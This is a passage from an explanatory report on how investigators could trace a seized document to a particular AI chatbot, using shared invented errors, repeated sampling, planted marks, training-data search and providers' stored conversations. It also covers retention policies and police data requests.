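Programmers often use packages, ready-made pieces of software that they install by name from a public registry. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Package names are short and follow conventions, so there are fewer plausible fake package names than fake paper titles, and models are more likely to invent the same one.

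In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models and checked the package names in their answers against the registries. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the mentions were invented, with 2,282 different names in all. On average, two models had in common 22 percent of the names that either had invented. The overlap was 34 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies, and 18 percent for two Claude models. Churilov was repeating an earlier study of 16 models by Spracklen and colleagues (2025), which found that 81 percent of the invented names each came from only one model.

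Invented names are less distinctive than they look from those figures, because the names that models repeat most are the ones they share. All five models invented the same 104 names, which make up 4.6 percent of the different names but 42 percent of the mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Each of the 104 appeared about 26 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for the others. Some of this gap is automatic, because a name invented by all five models has to appear at least five times, but 26 is far above that minimum.

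Investigators who found an invented name in a suspect's code could ask the suspected model similar questions to see whether the name came up again. It would therefore be most likely to reappear if it was one of the names that several models invent, which do the least to identify the model. Churilov asked each model each question only once, so the results don't show how often a model would repeat a name if asked the same question again. Repeating the questions would probably also have revealed more overlap between models, since a name missing from a model's list may be one it seldom produces.

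Some shared names are weak evidence that a model was involved at all. Of the 104, 54 are one edit away from the name of a real package, so a person could type them by mistake. Churilov suggests that models may produce the shared names because tutorials refer to a package by an informal name, or because the models apply a naming convention where it doesn't hold. Either cause could affect any model trained on similar text.

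Investigators also have to check that a shared error is really an error. An earlier version of Churilov's list included 26 entries that were correct code, in which a module's name differed from its package's name. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models and found seven exam questions on which at least 36 of them chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. If every chatbot gives bakers the same surprising step, an examiner should try it before calling it hallucinated.

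### Wrong answers from a short list

Models agree even more when they choose from a fixed set of answers. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions that had no true answer. One model made up a concept in a subject such as physics, wrote a four-option question about it, and marked one option as correct. A second model then tried to answer without knowing which option was marked. The experiment used 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families and 8,840 questions on 17 subjects.

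When the second model gave an answer, it picked the marked option 54 percent of the time, while guessing would give 25 percent. Agreement rose to 86 percent when the first model had written a paragraph about its concept before writing the question, even though the second model never saw the paragraph. On the questions written without a paragraph, models usually agreed most with themselves and with others in their own family. The researchers tried 340 of the questions and did much worse than the models.

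The questions did contain clues. After writing a paragraph, most models made the marked option the longest of the four in over half their questions. But Zhou and colleagues found that choosing the longest option couldn't by itself explain the models' success.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on real exam questions that both got wrong.

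| Questions | Models | Same option chosen | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concepts | 13 | 54% | 25% |
| Made-up concepts, with a paragraph written first | 13 | 86% | 25% |
| Exam questions, first collection | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Exam questions, second collection | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed somewhat more. But Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

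Suppose one model always gives a particular wrong answer and a second model gives it 60 percent of the time. Finding that answer in a suspect's notes would then favor the first model over the second by a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.60, or about 1.7. If the second model gave it 87 percent of the time, the ratio would be about 1.15. The ratio would be higher if the second model usually got the question right.

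The chance figures in the table assume that all the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. People may also choose the wrong answers that models often choose. These studies show that models share many errors, but they don't show how rare those errors are among people, which investigators would also need to know.

None of this research measured invented steps in protocols. Some details of a protocol have only a few plausible values, like the answers to an exam question. If two chatbots both recommended freezing the salt, I would expect them to choose the same round number of minutes fairly often. The freezing step itself is more like an invented title, because there are many other useless things one could do to salt. A strange step is therefore probably better evidence than a strange number, but someone would have to test that on the models in question.

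### Sampling the suspected model

Investigators can measure both properties for a particular error by asking the suspected model for the protocol many times. A fair test would go like this:

1. List the errors in the seized document before asking any model anything.
2. Ask people who haven't seen the document to write prompts that the attacker might plausibly have used.
3. Run each prompt many times, always in a new conversation, with the model version and settings that the attacker probably had.
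4. Keep every answer, including refusals, and have someone who doesn't know which model wrote them count the errors.
5. Repeat the test with rival models, and count the same errors in a suitable collection of texts that people wrote without a model.

With a dangerous protocol, the answers would be dangerous too, so the provider or a secure laboratory would have to run the test.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that the suspected chatbot says to freeze the salt in 40 of 100 answers, while none of 1,000 recipes written by people does. As in the previous section, the true rate among people could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, so the likelihood ratio favoring the chatbot over a person who made the error independently is at least about 0.40 / 0.003 = 133.

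Comparing the first chatbot with a second that freezes the salt in 30 percent of its answers gives a ratio of only 1.3, as in the first section's table. If the two chatbots and an unaided person were initially equally plausible sources, the first chatbot's probability would now be about 57 percent, the second's 43 percent and the person's less than 1 percent. The error would be excellent evidence that a chatbot was the source, but it would barely help identify which one.

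More sampling would give a more precise estimate of each chatbot's error rate, but it wouldn't widen a small difference between the rates. With 100 answers from each chatbot, a gap as large as 40 to 30 would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the true rates were the same. Investigators would need roughly 360 answers from each for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. But if the true rates are 40 and 30 percent, the ratio would still be about 1.3 after a million answers.

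For a rare error, the number of samples matters much more. If the suspected chatbot makes the error in 2 percent of its answers, a test with 100 answers has a 13 percent chance of missing it. If a rival doesn't make the error in 100 answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. To show that the rival's rate is probably below 0.3 percent, investigators would need about 1,000 answers without the error. Even then, the likelihood ratio favoring the suspected chatbot would be only about 7.

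### When the prompt is unknown

The test depends on guessing what the attacker asked, and small differences in a prompt can greatly change the error rate. When Naser also asked the models the questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. When Naser did request references, every model invented them at a rate 12 to 24 percentage points higher if the prompt asked for "recent" works than if it asked for "foundational" ones.

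How often a model invents things also depends on the subject. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 6 percent of GPT-4o's references on major depression were invented, compared with 29 percent on body dysmorphic disorder. Churilov found that questions written by a language model led to invented package names about twice as often as questions from a programmers' forum. Tests that use chatbot-written prompts could therefore give misleading rates.

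Testing a model with different software from the attacker's could also mislead investigators. Some chatbots look up relevant documents before they answer. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), this kind of lookup cut the share of invented Python package names from 24.7 to 11.5 percent, averaged over the models tested. If the attacker's chatbot could search the web, investigators should test the model with search turned on.

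One solution is to average over plausible prompts. Suppose the chatbot freezes the salt in 10 percent of answers to a plain request for a recipe, 40 percent if the user says they are a beginner, and 70 percent if the user asks for a reason for every step. If investigators give these prompts weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the average rate is

0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 31%

and the ratio against an unaided person is at least about 103. If the attacker had certainly made the plain request, it would be at least 33. Investigators should choose the weights before they see the results, since otherwise they could get almost any rate between 10 and 70 percent. They should also keep the error itself out of the prompts. Someone who asks "how long should I freeze the salt?" will probably get an answer in minutes, which says nothing about what the chatbot would have suggested unasked.

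The test works much better when investigators have the user's messages, even without the model's replies, as police partly did in the Brazilian case. If they have the exact wording, they can run the messages again and see what the model usually answers, although they still won't know what it answered that time.

### Old versions and fewer errors

A model's errors can change when its provider updates it. Naser compared an older and a newer model from each of two companies. Under the looser matching rule, the rate of untraceable references fell from 16.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 9.3 percent for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 19.2 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 22.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Investigators who test today's version may therefore overestimate or underestimate the error rate of the version the attacker used.

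Investigators may not even know which version they are testing. Churilov used DeepSeek's general model name, which was supposed to lead to V3.2, but some responses identified the model as V4 Flash, a later version. Churilov couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had switched models during the study or shortly afterwards. If a provider has withdrawn the right version from public use, investigators can test it only if the provider has kept a working copy. Otherwise, their best evidence may be answers that other people happened to save at the time.

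Models may also make fewer errors in future, though progress has been uneven. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, 35 percent of the responses from models first released in 2026 contained an invented reference, compared with 55 percent for all 26 models. One Claude model produced the fewest invented references, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. The lowest rate of invented package names among Churilov's five models was 3.63 percent, no better than the lowest rate in the earlier study, 3.59 percent.

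If the chatbot froze the salt in 4 percent of its answers instead of 40, the ratio against an unaided person would fall from at least 133 to at least 13, and most of its recipes would not contain the error. The remaining errors may also be less distinctive, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the models' companies and, where known, their size and design.

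### Marks planted on purpose

A provider could avoid some of these problems by planting marks in advance, as map-makers do with trap streets. The marks needn't be errors. Suppose five details of a bread recipe each have four values that work equally well, such as eight, nine, ten or eleven folds. The provider picks one value for each detail at random, keeps its choices secret, and has its chatbot recommend those values.

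A recipe written without the chatbot would match all five details by chance at most once in 1,024 times (4⁵). This would hold even if people's own choices tended to go together, because the provider's random draw is independent of them. A chatbot from another company with its own random list would match just as rarely, so the marks could distinguish two chatbots that make all the same mistakes. Unlike a watermark in the wording, the marks would also survive translation and note-taking. But if the baker's notes kept only two of the five details, the chance of a match would rise to 1 in 16.

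A provider could use such marks only where the choice doesn't matter, because a planted mistake would mislead every honest user who followed it. A demanding technical protocol may have few details that can safely vary. If the provider recognises a request as dangerous, refusing is better than giving a marked answer, so the marks would help mainly with dangerous requests that its safeguards had missed.

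The marks would also become less useful over time, because people would copy the marked values from recipes that users had published, without using the chatbot themselves. The provider would therefore have to draw new values regularly and record the dates. It would also have to keep the list secret, since anyone who had it could change the marked details or put them into a document to make the chatbot look responsible. The list could still become public by accident, as happened with Churilov's list of names that all five models invented. Churilov meant to keep the names private, but an earlier version of that list was online for six months before Churilov took it down, and someone else's copy is still public.

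## How can a model be told apart from the sources it learned from?

A strange step that appears both in a suspect's notes and in a chatbot's answers may have reached both from the same web page. Companies train models on papers, manuals, blogs and forum posts, and an attacker can read many of these too. A step can get into the notes by three routes:

- Direct copying: the attacker takes the step from a published source.
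- Copying through the model: the model learns the step from the source, and the attacker takes it from the model's answer.
- Invention: the model makes the step up, and the attacker takes it from the model's answer.

Repeated sampling works well for invented steps, because few people would think of the same one independently. It works much less well for steps already in print, because the attacker could have copied them without the model.

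### What the model changed

Suppose a baking blog tells its readers to freeze the salt, and a chatbot that learned from the blog passes this step on in a share r of its answers. Let k be the share of people who keep the step when they take notes, whatever they are copying from. If the seized notes include frozen salt, the likelihood ratio for copying through the chatbot over direct copying is

rk / k = r

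Since r can't be more than 1, a step that the source contains can never favour the chatbot over the source. If the chatbot follows the blog faithfully, r is close to 1 and the step is almost no evidence either way. More shared steps don't help, because twenty independent steps with an r of 0.95 have a combined ratio of 0.36, which slightly favours the blog.

Only what the model added, dropped or altered can be evidence that a text came from the model rather than from its source. In a made-up example, the blog's recipe has frozen salt, eleven folds, three cuts and a damp cloth over the rising dough, and the seized recipe differs in several ways.

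| Seized recipe | Blog's recipe | Chance if copied through the chatbot | Chance if copied from the blog | Likelihood ratio for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen salt | The same | 90% | 100% | 0.9 |
| Eleven folds | The same | 90% | 100% | 0.9 |
| Five cuts | Three cuts | 50% | 2% | 25 |
| A spoonful of honey | No honey | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| No damp cloth | Damp cloth | 88% | 40% | 2.2 |

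If the features are independent, the three differences favour the chatbot by a factor of 550. The frozen salt and the folds, which looked distinctive in earlier sections, contribute a factor of only 0.81.

The missing cloth is weak evidence because note-takers leave things out anyway. In this example, 40 percent of them omit the cloth, and the chatbot omits it from 80 percent of its answers. Notes taken from the chatbot would therefore mention the cloth only 12 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.6), compared with 60 percent for notes taken from the blog. If the seized recipe did mention the cloth, the ratio would be 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.2, which favours the blog by a factor of 5. A recipe with both the damp cloth and the five cuts would suggest that the baker had read both the blog and the chatbot's answer.

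Investigators can measure the values in the blog's column by asking volunteers to take notes from the blog and counting how often they change three cuts to five unprompted.

### How much a model adds to published recipes

Kvapil and Fajčík (2025), in *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*, looked for the sources of 20 recipes from Mixtral, an open-weight model. Students compared each recipe with 18 web pages. Only 8 of the 247 ingredients had no exact match. When the researchers searched again with the missing ingredient's name added, they found a recipe containing it every time. About five pages were enough to cover nearly all of a recipe's ingredients.

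The researchers conjecture that Mixtral uses only ingredients it saw in training. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a web search for a dish with almost any ingredient will find someone who has tried it, and the page may not have been in the training data. The recipe steps were harder to find. Twenty-nine of them (8.1 percent) had no exact match, although 12 of those were for making fresh pasta in a dish where all the web recipes used ready-made pasta. The researchers had also generated five versions of each recipe and kept the best one, judged partly by counting faulty instructions, which would have removed many of the errors most useful for tracing.

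A model can also leave a trace by using some published ingredients unusually often. *Cooking Up Creativity* (2025) found that GPT-4o's recipes were strongly biased toward certain ingredients that are rare in a large recipe collection. If 3 percent of published bread recipes and 30 percent of a chatbot's include honey, then finding honey favours the chatbot as the source over a randomly chosen published recipe by a factor of 10. Against a particular blog recipe that includes honey, the factor would be 0.3, which favours the blog.

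### Errors that models inherit

Models learn errors from published text as well as making their own, so investigators may be wrong to assume that an absurd error originated with the model. The best-documented example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless but technical-sounding phrase.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s printed in columns. The digitising process read across the columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the next. The phrase also appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

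If both explanations are right, the same nonsensical phrase arose twice independently. Most examiners would have called it an indicative error, since it seems so unlikely to occur to two people.

Snoswell and colleagues then gave several models passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently wrote the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, based on what is known about each model's training data. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out that many AI companies train on this archive, which could explain why models from rival companies have the same error. An inherited error may therefore be particularly poor evidence of which model an attacker used.

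The test's prompts contained text from the papers where the phrase originated, so the results don't show how often a model would write the phrase in answer to an ordinary question, which is the rate investigators need for tracing.

By April 2025, the phrase was in 22 papers, and nobody has established how it got into each one. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist first flagged it in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested that an AI model had picked it up from a 1959 article and that authors had then plagiarised the model's text. That can't explain the papers from 2017 and 2019, because GPT-3 appeared only in 2020. The later papers could have got it from a model, an earlier paper or the same error in translating from Farsi. Most of the articles Magazinov found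 had authors from Iran, which fits both a translation error and authors copying from one another. Screening software now treats the phrase as a warning sign of AI-generated text, but finding it in a single paper doesn't prove that a model wrote the text.

An invented reference can have a similar history. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) discusses a nonexistent paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar. Some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, although it looks like a typical model invention. Tay thinks people probably created it by garbling a title, merging two real papers or copying somebody else's reference list without checking. But the citing papers come from very poor sources, so Tay isn't sure their dates are right.

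Google Scholar made the problem worse. When it finds a reference to a work it can't locate, it may create an entry for that work anyway, and the entry collects citations like a real paper's. Careless authors see the entry and cite the paper too.

Tay doubts that models learn such references in training, because each one is too small a part of the data, but knows of no study that has tested this. The microscopy phrase is some evidence against Tay's view, because it was also rare and GPT-3 still reproduced it, at least when prompted with the surrounding text.

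### When a model's error becomes a source

Errors also spread from models into the literature. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained untraceable references and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. Journals therefore remove few of these errors, and other authors and later models can pick up the rest.

An invented reference also becomes harder to recognise when several authors repeat it. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. The reference with 43 citations would probably have passed, so their count may miss the invented references that have spread furthest.

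Suppose that in 2024 a chatbot invents the step of freezing the salt, in 2025 a blog publishes the chatbot's recipe, and in 2026 a new chatbot learns the recipe from the blog. A baker who freezes the salt in late 2026 could have learned the step from either chatbot or from the blog. Investigators who find only the blog and the new chatbot would probably conclude that a person thought of the step.

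Dates can rule out some of these routes. If the recipe appeared on the blog after the new chatbot's training data ended, the chatbot didn't learn the step from it in training. If the recipe appeared after the baker wrote the notes, the baker didn't copy it. Investigators should look for an archived copy, because a blogger can edit a recipe without changing the date on the page.

A step can also become more common over time, as the phrase "gently fold" did in the section on style. If frozen salt has spread from 0.5 to 4 percent of people's recipes, its likelihood ratio has fallen from 80 to 10. A fair comparison uses recipes that people could have read when the notes were written.

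### When the chatbot searches the web

The date when training ended matters less if the chatbot can search the web, because it can find a recipe posted that morning and pass it on, even if nothing like it was in the training data. The attacker could have opened the same page, and the chatbot may add little beyond finding it.

A model can also repeat errors from its sources. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the nonexistent paper, the answer was that the paper existed, and the source given was a web page from another journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the reference as fake by finding a social media post about it, but its answers changed with the prompt.

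Someone who tests the chatbot months later may get a different answer because the page has changed or the search returns another page. Links in a saved answer are valuable because they identify the page to compare with the notes. If the chatbot misread that page, its error can help show that the notes came through the chatbot. For example, if the blog says 230°C but the chatbot and the notes both say 220°C, the chatbot is more likely to be the notes' immediate source. Tay describes academic search tools in which ordinary software, rather than the model, inserts each reference from a database. These tools almost never cite a nonexistent work, but they can still misstate what a real one says.

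### Searching the training data

If a model's training data is public, investigators can search it for a common source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases all its training data. For one of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works like this:

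1. It finds the longest passages in the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. No passage can run past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together how common each token in a passage is, and keeps the passages with the lowest results. These tend to be long and to contain unusual words. For an 80-token recipe, it would keep four.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
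4. It merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the question and the answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer because the tool has already sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that starts there. It can then look up a phrase roughly as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

If the tool finds "fold the dough eleven times" on a blog, the step was public before the model learned it, and a person could have read it there. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the model's answer. The model may have learned the step from another page or combined common words itself. An older method, influence functions, estimates how much each training document affected an answer, but it needs far too much computing to use on trillions of tokens of training data.

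A failed search is even harder to interpret, because the tool misses any source that uses different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables and functions. The tool beat a rival method on 7-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a percentage measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name split a matching passage into shorter pieces, which appeared in many documents. The search would also miss a blog that says "give the dough 11 folds." Investigators would have to try many wordings and languages.

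### When the training data is secret

The developers of the best-known chatbots don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to search the web instead. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models with 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. Depending on the model, an average of 7 to 15 percent of the text consisted of passages of at least 50 characters that exactly matched the web text.

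The share was at least three times as high for explanatory writing as for creative writing, and it averaged more than 27 percent for encyclopedia articles. In a few cases, nearly the whole answer matched, often because the model had combined long passages from several pages. Protocols are explanatory writing, so a model's protocol is likely to share some wording with public pages. These were 2024 models, and the true overlap with their training data was probably higher because they had also learned from newer and possibly private text.

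Most people's writing in the same study had no matching passages. But a match with the web isn't good evidence that a model wrote the notes, because people also copy from it. Of 135 film reviews with at least 80 percent overlap, 122 were copies of other reviews.

Even a thorough search can miss the source. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes Common Crawl's main engineer, who says it is "absolutely not true" that the archive contains the entire web. A suspect may also have used a printed book or a private forum.

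The chance of a missed source can greatly weaken the evidence. Let q be the probability that a suspect who didn't use the chatbot worked from an undiscovered source that includes the frozen salt. If 0.5 percent of other recipes include it, the chance of finding it in that suspect's notes is

q + 0.005(1 − q)

With the chatbot's rate at 40 percent, the likelihood ratio for the chatbot is then:

| Probability of an undiscovered source (q) | Likelihood ratio for the chatbot |
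|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 1% | 27 |
| 10% | 3.8 |

Investigators would need to be very confident in their search before relying on the 80. The model's developer is in the best position to search because it has the training data. It may also have a reason to search hard, since finding a public source could help it in court. But if it reports that it found nothing, nobody outside the company can check how thoroughly it searched.

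### Does it matter if the method was public?

AI companies sometimes argue that a model's answer is irrelevant if the same information was already public. OpenAI made this argument after the Florida State University shooting, NPR reported.

Two American laws contain a similar idea. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks, but it excludes risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *California SB 53* (ETO AGORA, 2025) has the same exclusion.

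The argument is right that finding a public step in an attacker's notes is poor evidence that the attacker used a model. But if a chat log shows that the attacker asked a model for the method and received it, a public copy doesn't change where the attacker got it. Whether the attacker would have managed without the model is a separate question, covered in a later section.

The usual reply is that selecting and assembling scattered material is itself help. Suppose a loaf takes eight steps, the web offers four versions of each, and only one of the 65,536 (4⁸) combinations makes good bread. A chatbot that gives the right one has helped the baker considerably, even though every step was public. The combination can also be evidence for tracing, because it came from the model rather than from its sources.

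This reply depends on the model choosing steps well, since a model that combines incompatible steps may leave the user worse off than a published source would. The reply is also much weaker if someone has already published the complete protocol in one place, because an ordinary search engine could have found it. Investigators should therefore check whether any single source contained the complete protocol, as well as whether each step was somewhere online.

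The laws leave some room for this reply. The phrase "substantially similar form" could mean that the public version has to be assembled too, but neither law's definition of catastrophic risk explains the phrase. The exclusion also covers only "information", while the risks the laws list include "expert-level assistance" with chemical and biological weapons. A lawyer could argue that choosing the right version of each step, or correcting a user's mistake, is assistance. The exclusion only limits which risks developers have to plan for and report. It wouldn't determine whether a chatbot's answer contributed to a particular attack.

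## Can a document be matched to a provider's stored conversations?

A provider can often match a document to a conversation it still has. A long passage with the same wording as a stored answer is better evidence than any trace in the text alone. Short notes are much harder to match to a particular conversation, because a popular chatbot gives many users nearly the same instructions. The provider may also have deleted the conversation, and police usually have to name an account before they can read its contents.

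### Three ways to search

Suppose a provider has kept all its chatbot's answers and police bring it the bread recipe. The provider can look for a match in three ways:

- **Exact phrases:** A search for "so that it does not shock the yeast" would find the source of a pasted or retyped copy, but not of a translation.
- **Meaning:** A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then looks for the stored answer whose list is closest.
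- **Sequence of steps:** A program reduces each text to an ordered list of materials, amounts and actions, and counts how many line up. This suits the baker's shorthand note best.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed searching by meaning after finding that rewording defeated other detectors. If y′ is the embedding of the document and yᵢ that of stored answer i, the document's score is

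score = maxᵢ (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

An exact copy scores 1. The provider sets a threshold and reports a match if the best score exceeds it. Krishna and colleagues also tried BM25, an older search method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

They tested both on 300-token answers from GPT2-XL, a small early model, before and after a second program had heavily reworded and reordered them. The store held 3,000 answers, and every method had a false positive rate of 1 percent.

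| Method | Original answers detected | Reworded answers detected |
|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT, which uses token probabilities | 74.9% | 7.6% |
| Favoured-list watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| Stored answers, by meaning | 100% | 87.7% |
| Stored answers, by shared words | 100% | 97.8% |

Counting shared words worked better than comparing meanings, probably because even a thorough rewording keeps names and unusual terms. Counting shared words would work much less well if the text were translated into French.

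The main test used two stores of 15 million answers each. The search found 97.3 percent of reworded passages in the style of books and 80.4 percent of those in the style of Wikipedia. With stores of 1 million answers, it found 98.3 and 90.0 percent. If every further fifteenfold increase lowered each rate by as many percentage points as the first did, the search would find about 94 and 53 percent in a store of 30 billion answers. This is a rough guess that only a provider has enough stored answers to check.

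Short passages are harder to match here too. In a store of 2 million answers, the search found fewer than a quarter of reworded passages when given only about the first 20 words of each, and results levelled off at about 50 words. The baker's note has about 25 tokens and is far more abridged than anything in the test.

Later work is less encouraging about repeated rewording. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, describes a test in which five rounds of rewording sharply reduced detection. The survey notes that the text may have lost its original meaning by then, in which case finding no match would be correct. *SEFD* (2024) found that similarity scores stayed high after one model had paraphrased another's text, but the method needs a very large store and a lot of computing. None of these studies tested protocols or searched by sequence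 of steps.

### What a match adds

A watermark or an odd step can at best identify a model. A stored conversation also records the account, the user's prompts, the model version and the time. These details can answer several questions that earlier sections left open.

The prompts in a stored conversation show whether the method came from the user or the model. If the baker had asked for a translation of his grandmother's recipe, the conversation would show that the eleven folds came from him. The timestamp shows whether the answer is older than the notes. Investigators who sample a model repeatedly have to guess the prompt and the model version, but a stored conversation would give them both.

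A match identifies an account rather than a person, and the attacker may have found the answer online after someone else posted it. The chatbot may also have reproduced a published text word for word, so Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers search the training data as well.

### How many matches would arise by chance?

The number of stored answers that match by coincidence is roughly

expected chance matches = N × b × m

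where N is the number of stored answers, b is the share that are about the same task, and m is the share of those that fit the document. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a judge put the consumer ChatGPT logs that the company retains at "tens of billions", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. Suppose N is 30 billion and 1 answer in 100,000 is a recipe for white bread, which makes 300,000 recipes. The other figures below are also made up.

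| What has to match | Share of bread recipes that fit | Chance matches in the whole store | Chance of a match in one account with 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen salt, eleven folds and five cuts | 36% | 108,000 | 1 in 139 |
| All eight numbers in the baker's note | 1% | 3,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The exact wording of the 80-token recipe | 1 in 65,536 | 4.6 | 1 in 3.3 million |

The last row assumes that one token in five was free and that the chatbot had two equally good choices for each, which gives 2¹⁶ possible wordings. A 400-token answer with the same share of free tokens would have 2⁸⁰, so a chance match would be practically impossible.

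The three odd features that helped link the recipe to this chatbot are almost useless for finding the conversation, because the chatbot has included them in answers to 108,000 other users. As a chatbot repeats an error more reliably, the error becomes stronger evidence that the chatbot was the source but weaker evidence of which user received it.

Krishna and colleagues call such near-matches semantic collisions and expect long answers to differ enough to avoid most of them. Watermarks that identify users have a similar problem. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) found that two existing methods produce far more false detections when there are many users or the text is short.

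Other evidence can narrow the search. If the store covers two years and police know which week the baker wrote his note, the 3,000 matches fall to about 29. If they also know his town, there may be only one. Police who already suspect him can search his account alone, and a match there is far stronger evidence than the same match from a search of every account. The last column assumes that he asks about bread no more often than other users. If a hundred of his 2,000 answers were bread recipes, on average one of them would fit all eight numbers by chance.

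### How long the conversations last

Providers set their own retention periods, so investigators need the policy that applied to the account at the time. The periods below come from OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

| OpenAI service | Who decides how long to keep a conversation | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | The user | Erased within 30 days of deletion |
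| ChatGPT Team | Each user | Erased within 30 days, as are unsaved chats |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The organisation's administrators | Erased within 30 days of deletion |
| Developers' access (the API) | The developer, for some functions | OpenAI's logs erased after 30 days |
| API with zero data retention | Nobody, since OpenAI stores nothing | Nothing to erase |

OpenAI can keep data longer for legal reasons or, in the case of consumer accounts, for security. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI still promised deletion within 30 days in most cases in its July 2026 privacy policy, but said it might keep content from which it had already removed identifying details for training. A match with such a copy could show that ChatGPT wrote the text, but not who asked for it.

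A ChatGPT conversation is probably gone if the user deleted it two months before police first suspected that ChatGPT was used. If the user was on an app built on OpenAI's models, police should also ask the app's developer, who may have a separate copy.

The period from April to September 2025 is an exception. In 2025, a court hearing the New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep even deleted consumer chats and API content. The obligation ended on 26 September, but OpenAI said the following month that it would continue to store some data from that period. The order never covered Enterprise, Edu or zero-retention customers, and OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The company says it can use the stored data only to meet legal obligations. Those might include complying with a police warrant, though OpenAI also said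 it would not give the data to anyone "at this time".

In the same litigation, OpenAI had to produce 20 million conversations without users' identities. A district judge upheld that order in full, according to the legal news site Mondaq, although most of the users had nothing to do with the dispute. The logs are a sample for studying how ChatGPT affects publishers. OpenAI stores 30 billion logs, so any given conversation has a 1 in 1,500 chance of being in the sample.

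### What police need to get them

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires American police to have a warrant, or its equivalent, for the content of conversations. A subpoena is enough for other account information. The request must cover a specific period and "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve data for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a warrant.

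Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with OpenAI's Irish company, which requires an order under Irish law to disclose data. Police from other countries generally have to go through their governments, which could easily take more than 30 days. In an emergency that threatens life, OpenAI may disclose data without an order. It normally tells users beforehand, unless the law forbids this or the case is exceptional.

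Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that American law requires a warrant regardless of company policy. The Stored Communications Act protects the contents of electronic communications, and courts have treated search engine queries as contents. She sees no reason to treat prompts and answers differently from those queries. xAI's policy is looser than OpenAI's and mentions a subpoena, court order or warrant.

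Such requests are still rare. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025. The company disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to 62 of them. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one.

### Searching by content instead of by name

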